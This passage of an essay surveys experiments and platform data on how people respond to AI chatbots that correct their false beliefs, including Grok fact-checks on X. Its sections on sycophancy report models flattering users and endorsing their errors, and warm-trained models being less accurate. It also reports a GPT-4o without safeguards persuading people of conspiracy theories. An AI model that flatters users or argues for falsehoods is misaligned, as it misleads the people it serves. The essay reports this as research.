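#### What wrong answers do

The same results help to explain why DeVerna and colleagues found no benefit. Suppose the chatbots in the first experiment had matched ChatGPT 3.5's record on true headlines, with 15% right, 20% wrong and 65% unsure. The average change in trust in those headlines would have been

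0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 − 0.65 × 0.63 = −0.46

With the figures from the second experiment, the change would have been about +0.08. If a chatbot got 90% of true headlines right and 10% wrong, trust would rise by 0.74 or 0.88. The studies differ in other ways (DeVerna's participants, for example, read a fixed text and could not ask questions), but the difference in accuracy alone could explain the different results.

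He and colleagues' chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. People also followed the wrong verdicts, so some left the experiment worse informed. A conversational style may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong.

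#### Citing the user's own side

The sources a chatbot cites can also make its corrections more credible. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation, followed by an AI verdict that cited sources from their own side, the other side or a third party. Citing sources from participants' own side made the correction more effective when the false story favoured that side. This fits the earlier result for the "blue" fact-checker, whose warnings worked especially well against pro-liberal headlines.

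### Beliefs that belong to a party

The claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election is a better test of whether AI can change beliefs tied to group loyalty than belief in the Illuminati, which someone could probably give up without losing many friends. The election claim is a contested group belief among Republicans, and believing it signals loyalty to Donald Trump. Among participants in the 2024 experiments who chose this theory, belief fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group, only slightly less than the average for all theories.

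Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. A chatbot checked each person's specific claim, and in one version it also tailored its arguments to their values. Both versions reduced belief compared with an unrelated conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The appeal to values had no detectable additional effect.

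The strongest believers showed the largest drops, the opposite of what we would expect if people were protecting their identities. Regression to the mean may explain part of this, and people at the top of the scale also have the most room to drop. Still, these experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans are closed to evidence on the questions that define their side.

AI corrections can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories tied to prejudice. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue with people who endorsed such a theory (1,224 people took part, including the control groups). Belief dropped substantially, and participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

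#### A trial during an election campaign

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested a larger and broader group of 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people encounter it, although many of these voters already believed the rumours. Some voters talked to a chatbot and others read an article, both produced with GPT-4o, about whether non-citizens were voting or whether the voter rolls were full of dead people. A placebo group received material on other topics, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real news articles that promoted the rumours.

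Before the experiment, Republicans rated their agreement with the rumours at about 7 out of 10 and Democrats at about 2.5. Prebunking reduced agreement by 0.32 points immediately and 0.20 points about a week later. The immediate effect was in the same direction for Republicans, Democrats and independents. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, though only a tenth of participants were assigned to read it, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

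On a 100-point scale, the immediate effect would be about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 in the original conspiracy experiments. The effect was probably smaller because many participants barely believed the rumours to begin with, the conversation followed a script, and the averages include people who barely engaged. The rumour articles also worked against the correction, raising agreement in the placebo group by about 0.19 points. This trial is probably a better guide than the earlier ones to what a chatbot could achieve with ordinary voters during a campaign.

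Prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, with the largest increase among Republicans. When the researchers asked again after the election, the effect had shrunk and was no longer distinguishable from zero. After Trump's win, Republicans' confidence had risen by about a full point relative to other voters', several times their gain from the AI's prebunking.

Chatbots might correct beliefs more effectively if they reach people before a claim becomes part of a party's identity. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are still emerging.

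### How often corrections backfire

No randomised comparison in these experiments showed a group becoming more convinced of a false claim after an AI correctly disputed it. In their 2024 study, Costello and colleagues divided participants by many traits, including how important the theory was to them and how much they trusted AI, and estimated a drop in belief for every subgroup.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people judged a series of factual claims and opinions before and after seeing an AI's response. In 19.3% of cases, the person moved away from the AI's position. Some had misread the response, and the figure was 12.2% when the researchers used the position people thought the AI had taken.

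The true rate of backfire in that experiment was presumably lower than 12%. That figure includes people who became less sure of something after the AI agreed with them, and there was no control group to show how often people move a slider for no particular reason. People moved away from the AI's position more often when it sounded unsure, perhaps because someone who hears "I'm not sure, but this might be false" concludes that the case against the claim is weak.

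DeVerna and colleagues gave some people a button that revealed ChatGPT's verdict on a headline. Whether or not they pressed it, people with the button had almost the same discernment overall as the control group. Among those with the button, people who pressed it were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. That gap doesn't show that the corrections backfired, because these people may have chosen to check headlines that already seemed plausible to them.

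### Who agrees to be corrected

The participants in all of these experiments were volunteers, usually paid. More than 8,000 people began Boissin's survey, and 955 entered the experiment. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to people who attend conspiracy events or belong to conspiracy groups, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot. People who campaign for a belief may be the most likely to resent a correction and also among the least likely to sign up for a study and finish it.

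Even willing participants differ in how much correction they want. When DeVerna and colleagues made the fact-checks optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them, and the rest opened an average of 7.5 of the 40. If a conversation lowers belief by 12 points but only one in five believers would agree to have it, the average drop among all believers is 2.4 points.

Participants also gave their answers with no friends or fellow party members watching. Kahan's theory predicts less resistance in private, so the success of these conversations is at most weak evidence against it. Someone faces much more social pressure when Grok corrects their post on X in front of their followers.

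## Experiments on AI corrections: what people think of the AI

Only a few experiments have asked people to rate an AI that argued with them. On average, people rate a chatbot that contradicts them slightly lower than one that agrees with them, but they don't rate it badly. They become warier if they think it favours the other party. Researchers collected nearly all these ratings within minutes of the conversation, so they can't show whether any resentment lasts.

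### The same chatbot arguing for and against

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes three experiments with 2,724 Americans in total. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that would promote or debunk it. Both chatbots ran on the same model, so any difference in how participants rated them must come from the side they took or from how well they could argue it.

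The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The chatbot was about equally persuasive in both directions, raising belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale or lowering it by 12.1. Participants then rated the chatbot.

| Rating | Chatbot promoted the theory | Chatbot debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust in AI (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.51 | +0.37 |
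| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased to biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Amount of new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |

Trust in AI rose after both conversations, but less when the chatbot had debunked the theory. People also rated the debunking chatbot as less collaborative (*d* = 0.42), though its average rating was still on the collaborative side of the midpoint. They thought it no more biased than the promoting chatbot. The second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people, showed the same pattern, but the gap in collaboration was smaller (*d* = 0.28) and the gap in trust was only just detectable.

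Participants preferred the promoting chatbot, but they gave these ratings before they learned that it had misled them. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker scored the promoting chatbot's claims at 70 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 79 for the debunking chatbot's.

This is a relative penalty, which is some way short of resentment. If people had resented the debunking chatbot, they should have called it adversarial and come away trusting AI less than before, and the average participant did neither. (An average can hide people like Lars, whose opinion of the chatbot halved.)

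It is also hard to tell how much of the gap, if any, is a penalty for debunking, because nobody in the experiment had a neutral conversation. Suppose that chatting with GPT-4o about dogs and cats would have raised trust by 0.44 points, simply because it impressed people. Relative to that chat, debunking lowered trust by 0.07 points and promoting the theory raised it by 0.07. If the neutral chat would have raised trust by only 0.30 points, then even debunking raised trust more than a neutral chat would have.

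Costello and colleagues suggest that because people had picked theories they found partly credible, the debunking chatbot had to challenge their judgement while the promoting chatbot affirmed it. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants' belief in their theory started at about 55 out of 100 on average, so a chatbot arguing for the theory contradicted them almost as much as one arguing against it. Participants also heard less new information from the debunking chatbot, and some may have rated it lower because they found it dull.

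The result is also limited because the researchers analysed only unsure participants, those who started between 25 and 75 on the belief scale. This left out committed believers, who have more to resent. Someone at 55 can drop a theory without losing much pride. Only 56 people in the first experiment chose a theory about manipulated US elections, one of the few topics likely to signal party loyalty.

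The researchers then told people in the promoting group that the AI had given them false information, and sent them to another AI that corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is mildly encouraging, because people with a grudge against AI would not accept a correction from one minutes after learning that an AI had deceived them. However, the researchers' notice may have caused part of the drop.

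### Telling people that ChatGPT favours the other party

Victor resisted his chatbot because he suspected it was slanted. DiGiuseppe and Robison deliberately created that suspicion in an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026.

To find misconceptions, the researchers asked participants to choose between opposing statements on six economic topics and rate how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. Besides those about tax cuts and rent control, the misconceptions were that the government must balance its budget as a household does, that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens, that trade deficits make a country poorer, and that buying American makes the US richer. Of the people first recruited, 93% held at least one of these misconceptions. For each person, the researchers then randomly picked one topic that person had wrong.

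They then randomly assigned people to four groups:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- The general warning group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and are not the last word on contested issues.
- The light partisan warning group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about material from mainstream media, academia and progressive websites, and Democrats about material from cable news, X and conservative websites.
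- The strong partisan warning group read the same text plus some facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a real photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

Everyone then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had the same instructions whichever group it was talking to.

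Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 points after the light partisan warning, and 0.86 points after the strong one. The strong warning therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. It also reduced the share of people who gave up the misconception entirely, from 34% to 22%.

The general warning made no detectable difference, perhaps because people couldn't learn from it which way the AI might lean. A Republican who learns that ChatGPT leans left has reason to discount its case against tax cuts, but one who learns only that AI can be biased doesn't know which way to adjust. This fits the view that people treat a chatbot as a proxy for a political side, and it matches the Bayesian prediction about warnings of bias.

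The strong warning said that the chatbot had learned from the material of people's opponents and that the head of the company that made it had given those opponents money. Even so, almost three quarters of the chatbot's persuasive effect remained.

#### What the warning did to the conversation

People who read the strong warning wrote more to ChatGPT and, out of suspicion, argued with it more, but they were not clearly more dismissive.

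Afterwards, they rated it as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20). They also trusted chatbots in general slightly less (*d* = −0.10) and were less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy (*d* = −0.24). These effects are small, but the drop in willingness matters most for a truthful AI, because people can't benefit from corrections they choose not to hear.

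ChatGPT corrected people in all four groups, so these figures measure the effect of the warning, not of the correction. They would be evidence of resentment only if the unwarned group had also come to think less of the chatbot, and comparing the groups can't show whether it did. The experiment does show that the same correction can leave a worse impression when people think it comes from the other side.

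The researchers warned participants once, but Americans now hear similar warnings repeatedly from politicians, including in the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might stop noticing the warnings. In the control group, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among participants who were warned, the two parties did not differ detectably.

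### Strong partisans reacted much like everyone else

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the warning had a larger effect on people who care more about their party, as it should have if people were resisting to protect their standing in it. Strong partisans did not respond detectably more than weak ones, nor did people who said they would want to drop a friend who turned out to support the other party. The warning also worked whether or not the misconception matched the person's own party line.

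This counts against the identity account, but less than it might seem. The strong warning left agreement 0.22 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been, with a standard error (a measure of imprecision) of 0.056. If strong and weak partisans each made up half the sample, the standard error would be about 0.08 for the effect in each half and about 0.11 for the difference between the two effects. That difference would have to reach roughly 0.22 to be statistically significant, as it would if the effect were 0.33 on strong partisans and 0.11 on weak ones. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that was twice as large among strong partisans.

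The topics may also have been poor markers of group membership, since disagreements about the trade deficit rarely end friendships. A better test would give the same warnings to Republicans who believe that fraud decided the 2020 election.

DiGiuseppe and Robison themselves think the argumentative replies look most like motivated reasoning, in which partisans find ways to read the evidence that suit their side. But people who care only about accuracy also look harder at a suspect source. Nor is the Bayesian account free of trouble. It suggests that people who trusted AI most at the start had the most trust to lose and should have reacted most to the warning, and the researchers found no sign of that either. (The same imprecision applies.)

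The result favours the simpler explanation that people discount a source they believe is against them, even if their own political views are moderate. If so, an AI company's reputation matters for moderate voters as well as committed ones.

### Verdicts that suit one's politics

DiGiuseppe and Robison varied the chatbot's reputation and kept its message the same. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, did roughly the opposite, varying the verdict of an AI described as reliable. In three experiments, 804 people read that the AI had found an odd pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, it found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples, a verdict that would suit liberals. In another, it found that a judge had sided with environmental claims against companies unusually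 often, which would suit conservatives.

When the AI's verdict suited their politics, people were more willing to act on it, for instance by having the manager investigated. This held in all three experiments, even after the researchers adjusted for general attitudes to AI.

The results for trust were less consistent. The first experiment showed no clear effect of political fit on trust in the AI, but the second did show one. When the verdict suited conservatives instead of liberals, a person's trust rose by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to that of someone one standard deviation more liberal. The third experiment found an effect on trust for stories about gay rights but not for stories about the environment. In that experiment, people's general attitudes to AI predicted trust at least as well as political fit did.

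People therefore seem more willing to reject an unwelcome verdict than to turn against the AI that produced it. In the conspiracy experiments, people similarly rated the debunking chatbot as less collaborative but no more biased.

Liu and Moore expected political fit to sway conservatives more than liberals, but in the first two experiments it swayed liberals more. I put little weight on this because only about a fifth of those participants leaned right. Liu and Moore also point out, in line with the Bayesian account, that favouring a verdict that matches one's beliefs isn't always a bias.

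In these experiments, the AI accused a stranger and did not correct the participants themselves. A correction is more personal, so political fit might matter more when the AI disputes the user's own claim. The AI was also a simple pattern detector, which people may more easily see as neutral than a chatbot that argues back.

### When an AI makes the approach

People in most of these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked how people would feel if one contacted them. They ran the same experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom, with 1,800 people in each. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to get in touch. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or an AI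 chatbot to talk to them, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

The table shows how each change moved people's ratings on seven-point scales, with the US figure first and the UK figure second.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
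| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Poor opinion of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

Of the four differences in willingness to take part, only the fall of 0.23 in the UK when the aim was to persuade is statistically significant. The differences on all the other measures are significant.

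Announcing an intention to persuade raised people's sense of threat, which is what reactance theory is about, three to five times as much as having an AI deliver the message did. This suggests that a chatbot that says "here are the revenue figures" should annoy people less than one that says "let me change your mind about tax cuts", even if both give the same figures.

People objected to AI for a different reason, mostly that it was the wrong sort of thing to be doing this job, and they blamed the organisation that used it. We would expect this if people see an AI as somebody's tool. They were no less willing to take part, though, so disapproving of AI outreach may not stop people from engaging with it. In the UK, AI even had a relative advantage in willingness to take part among people who tend to avoid political conversations, perhaps because a chatbot is less likely to make them feel judged.

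People did not penalize persuasion by AI beyond the separate penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted they would. In the US the two penalties added up. In the UK they overlapped, so using AI lowered several ratings less when the campaign was already trying to persuade.

They also found that Americans with colder feelings towards people who disagreed with them objected more to the AI on four of the six ratings. British participants showed no such pattern. The American result seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that hostility to the other party made no detectable difference to how well a warning worked. Partisan dislike may affect how people feel about an AI more than what they believe after talking to one, which would explain both results. If so, experiments that measure only belief will understate the role of identity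 in resentment.

These people were imagining a conversation, and imagined conversations may be worse than real ones. They also had reason to be suspicious, because a rival campaign was behind the chatbot. Someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about tax policy is in a different position. The closest match to this experiment is an AI account that disputes a claim uninvited, particularly if people know that its owner takes the other side.

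### The appeal of a chatbot that agrees

A chatbot doesn't have to provoke anger to lose a user, since a more agreeable one may be a click away. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and people like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people on quarrels in their personal lives. (This is separate from the study of metaphors for AI, which Cheng also led.)

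In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the user in their position had behaved badly. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

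People rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, they trusted the flattering chatbot's competence about 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about a point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

Most participants presumably didn't see this as flattery. Cheng and colleagues report that people often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the preprint adds that such remarks were about equally common for both versions. Here again, people liked the disagreeing chatbot less but did not mainly see it as biased.

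One experiment compared the effects of flattery, meaning telling people they were right, and of labeling a reply as human. The researchers told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Flattery raised the intention to return by 0.96 points out of 7, and the human label raised it by 0.67. Flattery could therefore make up for the effect of the AI label on people's intention to return.

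As in the conspiracy experiments, the comparison has no neutral baseline. The researchers tried writing neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The results therefore can't show whether users were rewarding the flattering chatbot or punishing the critical one. The critical chatbot in the live chats was also instructed to disapprove, so some people may have rated it lower for being unfair. Criticism of how someone treated their sister is also a moral judgement, which probably hurts more than a correction about tax revenue.

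Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. People first gave their views on a subject such as gun control, then talked to a chatbot that validated those views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions (Tech Policy Press, *What research says about AI sycophancy*). PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that validation made the conversations enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues warn of people's "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI, and fear that it could create echo chambers.

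This preference may matter more in practice than hostility towards chatbots that correct people, because it is harder to notice. Resentment shows up in complaints and insults, but a user who gradually switches from a truthful chatbot to a flattering one may resent neither, and may sincerely report that the new one is more objective.

### The cost of making a chatbot warmer

One remedy is to make the same correction in a different manner, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support. When they rewrote replies in the style of a close friend, the flattering reply's advantage over the critical one in perceived integrity shrank, although the difference was only just significant. The friendly tone did not change how right people thought they were, so it did not make the criticism more convincing.

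Training a model to be warm is riskier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, defined warmth using the stereotype content model. They collected 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

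The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief to the question, such as asking for the capital of France and then saying "I think the answer is London." The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to endorse the user's error.

When people said they were sad, the gap on ordinary questions widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger made no significant difference, so the models were apparently more likely to comfort sad users than to placate angry ones.

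Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model, so the training had not simply made them less capable. Their answers were shorter, but this accounted for little of the gap in accuracy. The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the errors.

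A likely cause is that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If warm language and accommodating answers go together in the text that models learn from, training for one may also produce the other. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

A company that makes its chatbot friendlier so that users resent corrections less may also make it correct them less often. Its ratings would probably improve for both reasons, and the company could easily mistake the effect of fewer corrections for a drop in resentment. Ibrahim and colleagues do not think the trade-off is inevitable. They suggest training models on examples of people who disagree warmly and honestly, as skilled therapists do, but it is not yet known whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty.

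## What users of deployed chatbots do and say

Records from X and Reddit suggest that many people seek out AI corrections without being paid to, which experiments with paid participants can't show. The records also suggest that people favour the chatbot they associate with their own political side. They provide less evidence about resentment, because most of them cover the person who asked for a fact-check and not the person it corrected.

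### Requests to Grok and Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language posts on X that asked Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine with its own account there, to check a claim. Their figures have changed between drafts. The September 2026 version counts 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, Indicator reports in *Grok is this true?*

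According to Rand's summary of the February 2026 draft, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. People split similarly by party when He and colleagues let them choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker. But three quarters of the moderates in that experiment chose the left-leaning one, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation. They may have thought the *Guardian* was a better source than Breitbart.

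Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, who were about twice as likely as Democrats to have a post checked. Both chatbots also rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often. It is unsurprising that Democrats checked Republicans' posts, since earlier research cited in *Request a Note* (2025) found that people prefer to challenge posts from the other side. It is harder to explain why Republicans checked fellow Republicans. Some may have hoped the chatbot would confirm the post, or wanted to be sure it was accurate before sharing it.

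Republicans on X are therefore the most exposed to public correction by AI, and much of it comes from Grok, which they use more than Democrats do. Republican posters are the obvious people to study to find out whether Grok's corrections are making any large group resentful.

Three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 of the posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 matched a fact-checker's rating 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59.3%). The February draft used 100 posts and put Grok about nine points behind the fact-checkers. At the newer rates, a poster who objects to Grok's verdict could quite often find a professional who agrees with them.

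### The same fact-check with a name attached

The February draft includes a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks moved people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. People's responses split by party when the researchers disclosed that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they disclosed that it came from Perplexity. Rand adds that trust in Grok was also highly polarised.

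Republicans are more likely to use Grok, so they were presumably the ones who accepted its verdicts more readily. People were reacting to the chatbot's name, which is good evidence that they treat a chatbot as a proxy for a political side. If they had objected to AI in general, Perplexity's name should have put them off too. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is one of the best-known political figures in America, while probably few people could name anyone who works at Perplexity.

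A study by He and colleagues found that a chatbot's politics mattered much less, but it used chatbots built for the experiment. Users have had no chance to become annoyed with a new chatbot given left-leaning texts, whereas Grok has a famous owner and has often been in the news, including for changes its owner made to its answers.

### What people want from Grok

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, its first three months of answering in public on X. They used a language model to sort the messages by purpose. These are some of the categories, with examples from their data.

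| Purpose | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% | "Who is in this picture?" |
| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this real?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humour | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Harassment | 0.4% | "How can you be this dumb?" |

The harassment category contains roughly 700 messages, which mix insults aimed at Grok with requests for Grok to insult someone else. Open abuse of Grok therefore seems rare. But the sample contains only messages that Grok answered, so it would miss any angry users who complain to their followers without tagging Grok.

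Most users (76.8%) appear in the data only once. Because the data are a sample, some of these people will have tagged Grok at other times, and others may have been trying out a new feature, so a single appearance doesn't show that they were disappointed. People who appear more than once used Grok for debate more often than the rest did (18.6% of their messages, against 10.3%) and for verification less often, so some regular users seem to want support in an argument more than an impartial check.

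Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply received no likes or answers. The audience that might embarrass a corrected poster is therefore usually a few dozen people reading deep in a thread. The poster may not see the correction either, since many of the posts that Wack and Warren studied had thousands of likes, and someone with that many notifications could easily miss one reply.

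### Requests that are not really questions

To separate sincere requests from mockery, Wack and Warren had Claude classify 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 without showing it Grok's answers. Claude classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as not asking for verification.

That figure probably overestimates mockery. In the main analysis, which covers only posts that were still online and started a thread, about 14% of requests fell into those categories, so the rate among the remaining requests must have been around 60%. About half of the remaining requests concerned posts that had disappeared. Claude presumably had less information in those cases, although people may also delete the posts that attract the most mockery.

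These requests, sincere or not, come from the people who asked and not from the people Grok corrected. Suppose Joan doubts Victor's post about tax cuts and tags Grok, which replies that the claim is false. If Joan thanks Grok and Victor closes the app, the public record contains her thanks but not his reaction. A million requests show that a great many people ask Grok to check other people's posts, but they are no evidence that the people corrected accept the answers. Wack and Warren did not observe whether anyone changed their mind.

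Victor might also have been right. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. Among 39 professional fact-checking organisations, the figure is about 8%, because they mostly check claims that look false. If people distrust chatbots for debunking claims, as they do journalists, Grok should cause less ill feeling per verdict than professional fact-checkers, because it confirms a much larger share of the claims it checks.

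Americans seem to have a fair idea of how often Grok calls claims true. When Wack and Warren asked 1,000 adults in September 2026, the typical guess was about half the time. This suggests that the typical respondent doesn't think Grok is always contradicting people.

Grok does less well at showing its evidence. Only 30.4% of its answers linked to or named a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to things like "reports" and 9.8% offered nothing. Grok therefore usually misses the credibility it could gain by citing sources from the reader's own side.

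### Do people attack the person or the chatbot?

Caramancion compared corrections on X that people wrote themselves with corrections that involved Grok. For each of five false claims, including election denial and the idea that mass shootings were staged, he randomly picked ten corrections of each kind and checked whether the corrector was personally attacked over the next 24 hours. Of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections, 36 (72%) were attacked at least once, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

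A gap of 36 to 0 is too large to be luck. Even if the true rate of attacks on people who used Grok were 7%, which is about as high as these numbers allow, it would be a tenth of the rate for people who didn't. But it is hard to tell what caused the gap, because people chose whether to involve Grok. Those who did may be more polite, or less well known to the people they were correcting.

The two kinds of correction also weren't equally provocative. Caramancion counted a reply as a Grok correction even if it only asked Grok whether the claim was true, which accuses nobody, while a direct correction had to dispute the claim. To separate the effect of Grok from the effect of asking a question, he would need a group of people who asked other humans whether the claim was true.

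How he selected corrections may have widened the gap further. The sample included only corrections with at least one reply. When someone tags Grok, Grok's own answer is a reply, so a request could apparently qualify even if no human responded. A direct correction would normally have needed a reply from a person, who might be rude.

Caramancion counted an insult as an attack only if it was aimed at the person who made the correction, and this definition matters most for the question of resentment. If a furious poster called Grok a piece of woke garbage but didn't insult the person who tagged it, Caramancion would have recorded no attack. His result is therefore equally consistent with Grok making people less angry and with people insulting Grok instead.

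Researchers could settle this fairly easily by repeating the study in which automated accounts corrected people on Twitter. Half of the accounts would tag Grok, and the other half would write the same verdict in their own words. The researchers would then count insults to the account and to Grok separately.

### A chatbot that approaches rude strangers

The closest thing to an unrequested AI correction outside a survey is a field experiment on Reddit, a site of discussion communities run by volunteer moderators. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, worked with seven communities on subjects including cute animals, Indian politics and social skills. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they contacted people whose comments the moderators had removed for being toxic and invited them to talk to a chatbot about it. Some versions of the chatbot told stories, some appealed to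 the community's norms, and some encouraged people to reflect on what they had done.

About 12% of the people contacted responded, and 893 took part. Some hostility appeared in 21% of the conversations, and about the same share of participants showed some self-reflection. Many others gave short or superficial answers.

If 12% responded and a fifth of those were hostile, then at most 3 in every 100 people contacted were hostile to the chatbot in a conversation. That is a surprisingly mild reaction from people who had just been insulting strangers online. The chatbot's approach also mattered, with hostility as low as 11% and self-reflection as high as 38% for some approaches.

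Talking to the chatbot had no significant effect on how toxic people were over the following month, compared with a control group who agreed to take part but did not talk to it. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a positive conversation, and they suggest that the chatbot may have worked best on people who were already unlikely to offend again.

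The 88% who never responded are a bigger problem for measuring resentment, because they may have been indifferent, mistaken the message for spam, or been furious. The 12% who responded had agreed to talk, which makes them more like participants in an experiment than like someone who finds a Grok verdict under their post. The chatbot also criticised people's behaviour rather than their beliefs, and someone can admit to having been rude without being disloyal to their party.

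### AI corrections that need approval from both sides

X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker tested one such system on the live platform.

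According to Indicator, AI systems wrote about 11% of the notes that raters approved in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January 2026. Approval requires support from raters with different outlooks, so raters on both sides are willing to accept a correction written by AI, at least when it is short, they can check it, and the AI does not belong to their opponents.

These shares don't show whether raters like AI notes as much as human ones, because an AI system can write far more notes than a volunteer and may succeed with a smaller fraction of them. The raters are also people who signed up to judge corrections. The author of the corrected post can't veto a note, and may find one that both sides endorsed more humiliating than a reply from Grok that almost nobody saw.

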